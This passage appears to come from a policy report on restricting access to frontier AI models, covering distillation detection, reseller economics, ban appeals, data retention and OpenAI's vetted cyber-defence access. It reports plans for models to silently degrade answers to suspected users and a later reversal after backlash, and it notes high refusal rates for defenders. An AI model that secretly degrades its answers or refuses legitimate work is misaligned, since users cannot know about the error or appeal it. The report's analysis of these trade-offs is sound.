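A company can also rent computing power and use it to run an open-weight model or train its own. The cloud provider can see how many chips the customer rents and for how long, but it may not know what the customer does with them. Anthropic argues that access to chips matters for distillation too, because a company needs them to make use of the answers it collects.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes combining identity checks on cloud customers with a chip registry and checks on where chips are after sale. Ansari found that the big cloud providers' current customer checks are less rigorous than a bank's.

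US rules have mostly dealt with chips. In February 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* how the government expected companies to investigate their customers more carefully. On May 31 the Commerce Department clarified that American companies need a licence to sell high-end AI chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) notes that firms could keep running chips they had already bought. A Chinese company could also rent chips in someone else's data centre instead of buying them. The House Select Committee on China called the country's dependence on foreign cloud computing a weakness that the United States had not fully exploited.

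A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster reported that month. Because it applies to the chips, the rule seems to avoid the unsettled question of whether remote use counts as an export. But a data centre operator still has to find out who its customers are, who owns them, and whether they are renting the chips on someone else's behalf.

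## Detecting shared or resold accounts and withdrawing access

A provider can see when an account sends requests, how many it sends and how it pays, even if a relay hides who is typing. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published advice on using this information. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models through relays, cloud platforms and shared subscriptions. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The detection advice is useful even if the accusations are false, because ordinary resellers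 leave many of the same traces.

### Signs of a shared account

A pooled account has several users, but the provider sees a single customer. One sign of pooling is that the account is never idle. People sleep and take weekends off, so an account that is as busy at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. for weeks is probably used by a program or by people taking turns.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the agencies' other signals. One is a new subscription that quickly reaches its usage limit. Most people try a product before relying on it, but a relay operator may already have customers waiting. Another is a personal subscription used as heavily as a whole company would use it. Because the monthly fee is flat, each answer costs less when more people share the account. According to the agencies, Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions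 in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. A sudden change in the technical details that identify an account's user can also mean the account has a new owner.

Accounts that act together are probably the strongest evidence. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It also looks for similar prompts across accounts. One request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability, somebody is probably collecting training material.

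Operators try to hide these signs. The agencies describe systems that remove identifying information from requests, spread the work over many accounts, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

Honest customers can trigger every one of these signals. In July 2025 Anthropic told subscribers that some of the biggest fans of Claude Code, its programming tool, were running it 24 hours a day, and that it wanted to enable these "remarkable" uses (quoted in Willison, 2025). One user had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. A company that moves all its work from another provider will reach its maximum use on the first day. Forty students doing the same homework on a university network will send similar prompts at similar times.

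The content of the requests isn't conclusive evidence of distillation either. Distillers ask a model to explain its reasoning, grade other models' answers or generate training data. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier model developers, warns that all these methods also have benign uses. For example, a researcher testing a new model may use all three.

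APH Networks' *Anthropic* reproduces a PCMag report that some Claude subscribers were selling their logins to help pay for their premium plans. Such a subscriber would pass an identity check, as a paid stand-in would.

### How many flagged accounts are fraudulent

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 10 million accounts and 24,000 of them are fraudulent, the number that Anthropic linked to three Chinese companies in February 2026. A detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and flags only 0.5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags:

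24,000 × 90% = 21,600 fraudulent accounts

9,976,000 × 0.5% = 49,880 honest accounts

Only about 30% of the 71,480 flagged accounts are fraudulent, even though the detector is quite accurate, because legitimate accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by more than 400 to one. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose more than two honest customers for each fraudulent account it removed, and would still miss 2,400 fraudulent accounts.

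As with identity checks, a second signal helps most if it uses different evidence. Suppose the first detector measures volume and the second looks for payment cards shared with other suspicious accounts. Of the accounts already flagged, the second detector confirms 80% of the fraudulent ones and 2% of the legitimate ones. That leaves 17,280 fraudulent accounts and 998 legitimate ones, so about 95% are fraudulent. However, requiring both signals misses 4,320 fraudulent accounts that the first detector had caught.

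If the second detector looks for accounts without idle periods instead, it will help much less, because honest customers with very high volume often run programs overnight and will trigger both detectors. If the second detector also flags half of the honest accounts that the first one flagged, the fraudulent share rises only to 41%.

A human reviewer can consider things that neither detector measures, such as whether the customer has a plausible business. Suppose reviewers judge 95% of each kind of account correctly. The table shows the results when they review the flagged accounts directly and when they review only those that both detectors flagged.

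| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Fraudulent accounts identified | Honest accounts wrongly identified | Share that is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume alone | 21,600 | 49,880 | 30% |
| Volume, then idle periods | 17,280 | 24,940 | 41% |
| Volume, then shared payment cards | 17,280 | 998 | 95% |
| Volume, then human review | 20,520 | 2,494 | 89% |
| Volume, then shared payment cards, then human review | 16,416 | 50 | 99.7% |

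Human review is expensive. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 71,480 accounts would take almost 12,000 hours, and reviewing only the 18,278 with shared payment cards would take about 3,000. The provider would have to keep reviewing accounts, because operators replace the ones it closes.

### Why banned accounts come back

A reseller can afford to lose accounts as long as each one earns more than it cost. Resale pays while:

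(income per day) × (days before the ban) > cost of a new account

If an account costs a reseller $20 and brings in $5 a day, the reseller breaks even on day four and loses money if the provider bans the account before then. If the provider takes two weeks to ban it, the account brings in $70, enough to buy three replacements with $10 left over.

A reseller's profit depends on the average revenue from all its accounts. Suppose a reseller buys ten accounts for $200. The provider bans nine of them after one day but doesn't notice the tenth for 40 days. The nine together bring in $45 and the tenth brings in $200, so the reseller still makes a profit of $45. Finding the few long-lived accounts can therefore matter more than banning the rest faster.

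Providers can also make new accounts more expensive. If the reseller has to pay a stand-in $20 to pass an identity check for each account, the total cost rises to $40 and breaking even takes eight days. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says operators exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Lower usage limits for new accounts also help by reducing the reseller's income. Halving it to $2.50 a day delays the break-even point as much as doubling the cost, but the limits also inconvenience honest new users with a lot of work to do.

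The rule helps least against stolen access, which may cost the user almost nothing. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described criminals who used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They would not have lost the price of an account even if the key had been banned on the first day.

A company that distils a model wants answers that may save it months of work, so it may keep buying replacement accounts at a cost that would ruin a reseller trying to earn $5 a day. Quick bans still slow the company down, because it has to keep moving its work to new accounts.

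### From a warning to a ban

A provider that suspects an account is shared or resold can start with a milder response than closing it. This does less damage if the suspicion is wrong, but it may also do less to stop a reseller.

| Response | Effect on a reseller | Effect on a wrongly suspected customer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Costs nothing and reveals that the provider has noticed | A message to answer |
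| New identity check | Costs the price of a stand-in | A few minutes' work, or loss of access if the check fails |
| Slower service | Reduces daily income | Delays, or work that stops at the limit |
| Weaker model, with a notice | Drives away customers who paid for the better model | Worse answers, but a reason to complain |
| Altered answers, without a notice | Reduces the value of the answers until the operator notices | Worse answers and no explanation |
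| Ban | Costs the price of a new account | No access unless an appeal succeeds |

In 2025, Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits on its Claude subscriptions, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It told VentureBeat that account sharing and reselling were affecting performance for everyone, but it also wanted to limit a few very heavy users who had broken no rule. A provider can enforce such a limit without deciding who is a reseller, because it applies to anyone whose usage reaches it.

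OpenAI has the most detailed published procedure for suspending access, though it covers suspected hacking, not resale. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw a model when an organisation's suspicious requests pass a threshold. If a business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so one customer of a small software company could cause all the others to lose access. A business that needs its access back before the seven-day suspension ends can contact support.

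In Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI has switched suspicious requests to a weaker model. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), OpenAI can switch all of an account's requests to that model after repeated flags, until the user gets approval through the trusted access programme or the restriction expires. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that automated systems can mistake legitimate work for misuse, and Vaughan found dozens of reported false positives in Codex's public list of issues.

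At first, some users didn't know about the switch. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying Codex user reported that the tool became slower and felt different one afternoon in February. The user found in detailed logs that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI planned to add notices with a link to its trusted access programme, according to a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. By April, the product had a notice, according to Vaughan.

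### What appeals reveal

A customer who knows about a restriction can appeal, and appeals help the provider find its mistakes. Anthropic (2026) reported that in the second half of 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, which is about 3% of those appealed and about 0.1% of all bans. The proportions were similar in the first half of the year, when it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025).

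More than one ban in a thousand may have been wrong, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, and many honest people may have given up or moved to another service. If 1% of the banned accounts belonged to honest customers, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 14,500 people and reinstated at most 1,700 of them. Reviewers can also wrongly grant or reject appeals. The figures cover bans for every kind of violation, so they don't show how accurately Anthropic identifies resellers.

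A provider could measure its errors better by reviewing a random sample of all its bans, including those nobody appealed. If experienced reviewers examined 1,000 banned accounts without knowing the original decision and found 20 that shouldn't have lost access, the provider would know that roughly 2% of its bans were wrong.

### Changing answers in secret

The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A developer can limit how deeply the model reasons, have it reach correct answers by different routes, or make its style inconsistent. The developer can also switch suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when the model they are using has changed.

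They recommend secrecy because an operator who knows about the change can avoid it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as the operational reason for treating suspects differently from researchers. The break-even rule strengthens the case for secrecy, because an operator who loses an account can buy another the same day, whereas one who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for answers that are less useful for training.

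The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that the government is advising companies to degrade service for people on suspicion, without proof. An ordinary customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers and has no way to know, so they can't appeal, and the provider loses its best source of information about its mistakes. In the example with 10 million accounts, a provider that acted on volume alone would degrade service for 49,880 honest customers.

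Secret changes may also fail against the operators they are meant for. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller that compares thousands of answers every day is more likely to notice a decline than a small business that asks for help with a contract once a week.

Anthropic had already faced this objection in June 2026. When it launched Fable 5, it disclosed in a 319-page document that it would make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and that users wouldn't see when this happened. Willison (2026) quoted the passage and criticised a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic planned to alter the prompt or adjust the model itself, rather than switch to a different one, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

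The hidden safeguard shows how customers react to secret changes, although it wasn't aimed at distillation, for which Anthropic's interventions were visible. After a day of criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would openly switch to the older Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for any refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

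Some secret changes are much less harmful than others. A customer who gets a correct answer with a different explanation loses little, but one who unknowingly gets a weaker model may ship faulty code. A provider could therefore use only harmless variations on suspected accounts and reserve the weaker model for accounts that a person has reviewed. Even then, the weaker model would affect a relay's ordinary customers, such as students who have no part in distillation.

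Providers can also add a controlled amount of random noise to the model's outputs, which makes the model harder to copy. This technique, a form of differential privacy, doesn't require the provider to identify anyone. But stronger noise makes the outputs less accurate, including for legitimate customers if the provider applies it to everyone.

### Why detection needs logs

A provider can use the times of an account's requests to tell that it is never idle, without storing the prompts. To recognise that 300 accounts are sending variations of the same prompt, the provider needs the text, or at least a fingerprint calculated from it.

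The most sophisticated misuse can involve many small tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that Anthropic can't detect this by checking each exchange separately and then deleting it. A filter can't connect a harmless question on Monday with another on Thursday unless somebody has kept the first. Logs also help protect customers, because a provider that knows how a company normally uses its account is more likely to notice when a thief takes it over.

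Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from their launch in June 2026. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic stored no data, and that it also applied on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

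Many customers still objected. One commenter on lebovic's forum post, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, pointed out that a programming agent's traffic contains practically a company's entire code, and that Anthropic promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". Rules may also restrict who can see the client information held by banks, hospitals and law firms. If a supplier stores such data, these organisations may have to notify clients and change contracts.

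Anthropic dropped the requirement in early September, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

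Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. In November, the default minimum retention period for its most capable models, including Fable 5.2, was still 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible companies could temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal work, but Anthropic could withdraw this option if they misused it. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that an API customer whose data is normally not retained can also turn on retention for a single workspace. A bank could then give its programmers access to Fable without having its lawyers' conversations stored.

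Letting customers investigate their own warnings works well when the customer is the victim. A bank with a stolen key wants to find the thief, and its staff know better than Anthropic which activity is normal. But a customer that is itself responsible, such as a relay posing as a software company, would ignore the warning. The operator of the life-science platform that Anthropic banned in 2026 had hidden its users' requests behind a zero-retention arrangement. Customer-held storage is therefore safest for organisations that the provider has vetted thoroughly, and the provider still needs its own signals, such as volume and payment details, to notice when its vetting has failed.

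### Sharing evidence between providers

An operator can stay below each provider's threshold for investigation by dividing its requests among several providers. Suppose each of four providers investigates any group of accounts that sends more than a million requests a week. An operator that sends 800,000 to each gets 3.2 million answers a week without being investigated. If the providers compare their logs and find the same network addresses in all four, they can recognise a single campaign.

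The agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to exchange network addresses, website names, request volumes and timing patterns, none of which has to include the text of a conversation. An aggregator may see which customer sent a request, while the developer sees which requests look like distillation, so each may have information the other lacks. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. According to ASIS International, the White House promised in April 2026 to help American companies coordinate.

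Competitors have no established way to exchange such evidence. SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't specify who should organise the exchange or what legal protection the participants would have. Companies may hesitate to reveal how much of their traffic is fraudulent or to give rivals information about their customers.

Sharing also does little against distillation from bought transcripts, because the conversations come from legitimate users (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

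Shared evidence can also spread mistakes. A network address may belong to a university or a VPN with thousands of users, and if one provider wrongly bans a customer, that customer could lose access to every provider within a day. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence, with the date and the reason for suspicion, instead of the decision to ban. Each can check the address against its own records before it acts, and the provider that reported the customer can tell the others if the customer wins an appeal.

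## What restriction costs and how it changes use

Even when an access check makes no mistakes, the developer has to pay for it, applicants spend time on it, and anyone it keeps out loses the use of the model.

### Who bears the cost

For the developer, the checks may be the smallest expense. Suppose a verification company charges $2 per applicant and a subscription costs $100 a month. Checking 100,000 applicants would cost $200,000. The developer would lose about as much revenue in a year if the checks drove away 167 subscribers. It would also have to pay people to review applications and answer complaints.

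Some customers put off upgrading or leave because of these checks. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher wrote that the lack of trusted access was the only reason they hadn't moved to a premium plan for Codex. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user who passed Persona's check in August 2025 but still didn't get access complained of having to switch to competitors to keep working.

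Individual users also pay for equipment. The manufacturer Yubico sells OpenAI's users a pair of hardware security keys for $68 (Jadhav, 2026, *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries*). Forrester adds the cost of shipping keys and replacing lost ones. It also warns that people with limited dexterity or vision may find keys harder to use, and that keys may not be sold in some countries, which would exclude people there from the strongest models.

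A fixed cost like this matters most to people with little to gain. A researcher who looks for software flaws at weekends pays the same $68 as a criminal who expects to earn thousands.

Refusing a defender access to a model can also harm people outside the programme, because the software they rely on may stay vulnerable for longer. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives examples of what approved defenders in Europe have found. CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used OpenAI's models to help identify six vulnerabilities in MikroTik router software, and the manufacturer released fixes. In a European review of 27 software projects that used several frontier models, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. However, OpenAI chose these examples, and it doesn't say how many of the flaws a model with standard safeguards would have found.

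### An individual's path to Daybreak Blue

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue, the lower level of OpenAI's trusted access, can drop out at any of six points.

| Requirement | What the applicant needs | How an honest applicant can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Region | To be in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak | OpenAI doesn't offer it there |
| Paid plan | An eligible subscription | The price is too high, or the plan lapses later |
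| Account security | The stricter login setting, with two secure ways to sign in | The applicant's work account can't use the setting |
| Hardware key | At least one key of an accepted kind | The key is too expensive, hard to buy or the wrong model |
| Identity check | An identity document that the software can read | The software rejects the photos |
| Review | OpenAI's approval | OpenAI refuses without explaining why |

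OpenAI lets applicants start the identity check only after they have the plan, the security setting and the key, so they pay before they find out whether they qualify. In the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, an applicant describes subscribing to a $100 plan and buying a €94 key to meet the requirements. The applicant has lived in Estonia since birth but has Russian citizenship, and uses an Estonian residence permit as identification. OpenAI lists residence permits among the documents it accepts, but Persona's software rejected every photo of the card, whatever the lighting or background.

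OpenAI doesn't offer the security setting for accounts that a company manages or whose email domain a company has claimed, but people with individual approval need it even if they belong to a business workspace. This explains why the user in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* had to change email addresses. The user's work address wasn't eligible for the setting, so OpenAI's support team suggested a personal one. OpenAI wouldn't approve the new account, and the old one, though approved, couldn't meet the new rule.

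Applicants have the least control over the final review. Several people on the forum passed Persona's check and then got a message that OpenAI couldn't verify them or that their account was ineligible. The researcher who wanted the Codex plan was one of them, although a colleague on the same team got approval after a few attempts. Another user believed that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts, but gave no source. Applicants also can't predict when they will get a decision, since OpenAI says only that the check may be quick and that the rest depends on a broader review.

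Approval can end for reasons unrelated to security. One user lost it in July 2026 because their paid plan had lapsed. OpenAI told them by email that they could subscribe again and reapply. They did so with the same identity documents as before, but repeatedly received prompts to retry.

What an applicant gains depends on their work. In August, Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, with standard safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests involving advanced attack techniques. With Blue, it complied with 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red approval, complied with 95%.

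These requests are the kind of work Red is for, so the test doesn't measure how useful Blue is for analysing malware or checking a patch. But an independent researcher who studies attacks would have bought a key and handed over a passport for almost no benefit. Blue also makes no difference on OpenAI's newest models. Some people who don't apply may have decided it isn't worth the trouble.

### The moving deadline for hardware keys

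OpenAI appears to have postponed its hardware-key rule twice, and it also made the rule stricter. On April 30, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individuals using its most permissive cybersecurity models would need the stricter login setting from June 1. The rule then allowed a passkey stored in software. By August, the start date was September 1 and the rule required a physical key.

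In August, OpenAI's instructions still gave individual users until September 1 to set up a key. Later versions give existing users until October 1, but Yubico (2026) announced on September 1 that the requirement was taking effect that day for all members of the programme. New applicants may have needed a key from September while existing users had an extra month, but OpenAI's instructions don't explain the change.

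The delays left some approved accounts with weaker logins for longer, but they also gave people time to get a security key. Yubico did not extend its discounted bundle to ten more countries, including Japan, Mexico and Egypt, until September 1. Without the extra month, existing users there would have had to buy and register a key that same day.

### The verification error of August 2026

On August 19, 2026, users began reporting that their Daybreak Blue approval had disappeared. One user had held it for more than a month and another for a day. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, an OpenAI representative blamed a technical issue that had affected "a limited set of users" and said they would have to verify again. OpenAI apologised but didn't say how many people were affected.

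Many people in the thread couldn't get verified again. Some couldn't start the process. One person failed three times, and the system then blocked further attempts. Another wrote that OpenAI's support team had confirmed the technical issue and told them to reapply. After the new application failed, support said it couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result.

The users assumed that OpenAI had deleted valid approvals, and some of them probably did qualify. But according to OpenAI's help page, the company corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The faulty process may have approved people who hadn't met the requirements, which would explain why so many of them failed verification the second time. OpenAI's public statements don't establish whether this is what happened.

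Either way, honest users lost a tool they were using for work, and several said they had no warning. OpenAI could have emailed them first and left their approvals in place for a week while they verified again. That extra week would have been safer if the error had deleted valid approvals than if it had let in people OpenAI knew nothing about.

OpenAI's instructions at the time ruled out retries and appeals. By November they allowed another attempt when the system offered one.

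### How many defenders get through

Losses at each step of joining a programme add up. In an invented example, 10,000 defenders would qualify and 60% of them apply. The developer approves 85% of the applicants, and 90% of those approved finish setting up their accounts, so 4,590 defenders get access.

| Stage (illustrative figures) | Defenders remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 10,000 | None |
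| Applied | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Approved | 5,100 | 900 |
| Finished setup | 4,590 | 510 |

More than half of the eligible defenders end up without access, although no single step loses more than 40%. About three-quarters of these 5,410 defenders never applied, so the developer has no record of them. It would see 6,000 applications and 4,590 active users, and might conclude that its programme works for 77% of defenders when it reaches only 46% of those eligible.

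The order of the steps also affects how much rejected applicants spend. The example puts approval before setup, but OpenAI requires individuals to set up their accounts first. With the same percentages in that order, 5,400 of the 6,000 applicants would finish setup and 4,590 would get approval, so the final number wouldn't change. But 810 people would have bought a key and then failed to qualify, spending about $55,000 in total at $68 each. They could still use the keys to protect other accounts.

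OpenAI may have put the key purchase before the identity check to save money, since people who won't buy a key never reach the check. This order also ensures that every approved account has a key.

Inconvenience can also change who applies. Suppose that ten of the 6,000 applicants are criminals, and that a tedious new form discourages half of the honest applicants but none of the criminals, who expect to profit. The share of criminals then doubles, from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 300, so a form that provides no useful information about the applicants leaves the developer with a worse pool.

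The available figures on real take-up can't replace these percentages. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported on September 3 that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. It didn't include the number of people who had applied, given up or been refused. The count also predates the October deadline for hardware keys, so it can't show how many users that rule drove away.

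The number of users is also a poor guide to how much they use the models. OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its cybersecurity work. One organisation with that level of use may use the models more than thousands of independent researchers combined.

### Where the others go

The simplest alternative is the standard version of the same model. Biometric Update reports that members of OpenAI's programme who don't meet the hardware-key rule return to standard access and can still use ChatGPT. This makes little difference for most work, but it can be a serious loss for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the frontier models.

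Some people stop asking questions that the standard model might have answered. One applicant on OpenAI's forum was paying £90 a month and wanted to audit their own code. OpenAI's filters regularly flagged the requests, and the company had refused the application for trusted access without giving a reason. The applicant now worried that any security question might lead to a ban.

Others go to a competitor. At least four people in the thread that includes the Estonian applicant said they had moved to Claude after failing to get approval from OpenAI, at least one of them temporarily. Some praised Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as quick and easy, and the researcher who wanted the Codex plan said Anthropic had approved them instantly. These accounts show that some people switch, but not how often, because a forum for OpenAI's customers attracts people with complaints about OpenAI. Anyone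 Anthropic refused would probably complain somewhere else.

A defender who leaves OpenAI's vetted programme for another developer's still has to identify themselves, so OpenAI loses a customer but security suffers little. However, developers may compete for these lost sales by making their checks easier to pass. A criminal can also apply to several developers and needs approval from only the least careful one.

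Forrester expects some users to respond to identity checks by running their own models. Open-weight models lag behind frontier models by several months, but much routine work doesn't need the latest model. For a developer that wrongly refuses a user, this switch is the worst result, because the developer loses the revenue and can no longer see any misuse.

Some people manage without access to AI models. The larger study of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban found no significant effect on programmers' overall output, but models now do much more of a programmer's work, so the same ban would probably reduce output more today.

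Relays are a realistic option mainly for people a developer won't serve because of their country or employer. A defender in Ohio whom OpenAI refuses can legally buy standard access to several good models, and has little reason to send an employer's code to an anonymous seller.

### Why cheap relay access proves little

Drawing on Qian's account of the Chinese market, Uren puts relays' discount at 70% to 90%, so Claude use that officially costs $100 would cost between $10 and $30. A region block can still be a substantial barrier at these prices, even though people who evade it seem to save money.

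A relay can get its supply for almost nothing by using stolen API keys or collecting the free credits that come with new accounts. Suppose it pays $5 for access that would officially cost $100, and charges customers $10 to make a $5 profit. If the developer then introduces checks that force the relay to spend another $15 on stand-ins and replacement accounts, the relay has to charge $25 to make the same profit. That is two and a half times its old price, but still 75% below the official one.

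Part of the discount also comes from the developers' own pricing. A flat monthly subscription can give a heavy user far more usage than the same money would buy through the API, so a relay that shares one subscription among several customers can undercut the API price without stealing anything.

Buyers may not get the model they paid for either. If a relay charges $20 for $100 worth of use but secretly answers half the requests with a model that is free to download, the customer gets only $50 worth of the real one, a discount of 60% rather than 80%. The tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest this substitution is a real risk.

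Relays carry other risks for the buyer. If the relay sells its customers' conversations, a programmer who saves $80 may have given away their company's source code. The service can also shut down without warning. A student can tolerate that, but a business that relies on the model would need a second relay, or staff who can switch to another model at short notice.

The sellers' prices also don't reflect users who won't use a relay at all. A hospital that won't send patient records through an unknown server, for example, would refuse even at a 95% discount, so the region block does keep it out.

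Uren's figures are for access to Claude in general, so they don't show what a relay would charge for a vetted tier, where a banned account is much harder to replace.

### Making access easier for honest users

A developer can wait to ask for identification until someone does something risky. Forrester points out that a person who wants a summary of a sports team's strategy doesn't need a high level of identity assurance. If a check takes five minutes, checking 100,000 users takes more than 8,000 hours of their time, while checking only the 1,000 who trigger a warning takes about 83. However, the check may interrupt urgent work. A developer could reduce this problem by telling users which activities lead to a check and letting them complete it in advance.

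Organisations can save even more time with a single approval, as OpenAI requires them to apply only once to use Daybreak through the API, ChatGPT and Codex. In September, OpenAI also promised Daybreak Blue at half the usual price to every verified federal, state, local or tribal government entity in the United States. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the agreement behind this offer, which covers a public workforce of about 23 million people, only some of whom work in security.

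When OpenAI announced its stricter login setting, it said organisations could attest that their own single sign-on resists phishing instead of following the hardware-key rule for individuals. Without this option, a company with 200 security staff would spend $13,600 on keys, at $68 a pair, and each person would need a separate identity check. The option requires the developer to trust the organisation to choose its users carefully.

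None of this helps people who work alone, and they face the longest list of requirements. A professional association or an open-source foundation could apply on behalf of its members, confirm who they are, and remove anyone who misused the model. The developer would then have to vet the association as carefully as it vets a company, since a careless association could give access to hundreds of people whose identities it hadn't checked.

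Cost is probably the easiest obstacle to remove. OpenAI has committed $1 billion, to be spent over about six months, to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources. Two security keys for each of 10,000 people would cost $680,000 at Yubico's price, less than 0.1% of that sum. But a subsidy can add another step. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks organisations to fill in a separate form, and says this guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. A water company with one overworked technician may not complete the form. A discount that came automatically with approval would be simpler.

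OpenAI could change the order of the steps at almost no cost. It could check the applicant's region and identity first, give a provisional answer, and then allow two weeks to buy a key. This wouldn't weaken security as long as applicants got access with reduced safeguards only after registering the key. OpenAI would have to pay for more identity checks, but applicants would no longer buy equipment for a programme that then rejected them.

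Applicants could also reuse a check they have already passed. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, but someone verified for one has to start again with the other. Forrester suggests that employers could build on the checks AI companies have already done. With the applicant's consent, the developers could also build on each other's checks. Each would still decide for itself whether to grant access, but someone who had trouble scanning a residence permit wouldn't have to photograph it again.

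Forrester would also replace the physical key with a software passkey tied to one device, with secure synchronisation and continuous checks on how the person uses the account. This would be more convenient, and users wouldn't have to wait for a key to be delivered. But synchronisation would bring back the risk of copying that physical keys avoid. The software option makes more sense for Blue, where a thief gains fairly little from a stolen account, than for models that will help with advanced attacks.

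Some defenders may never need to apply for access. By September, OpenAI's partners had announced more than 35 products and services that use its cybersecurity models. A small bank can buy one of these from a security firm it already works with and leave the firm to deal with OpenAI's requirements, but the bank can then use the model only in the ways the product allows.
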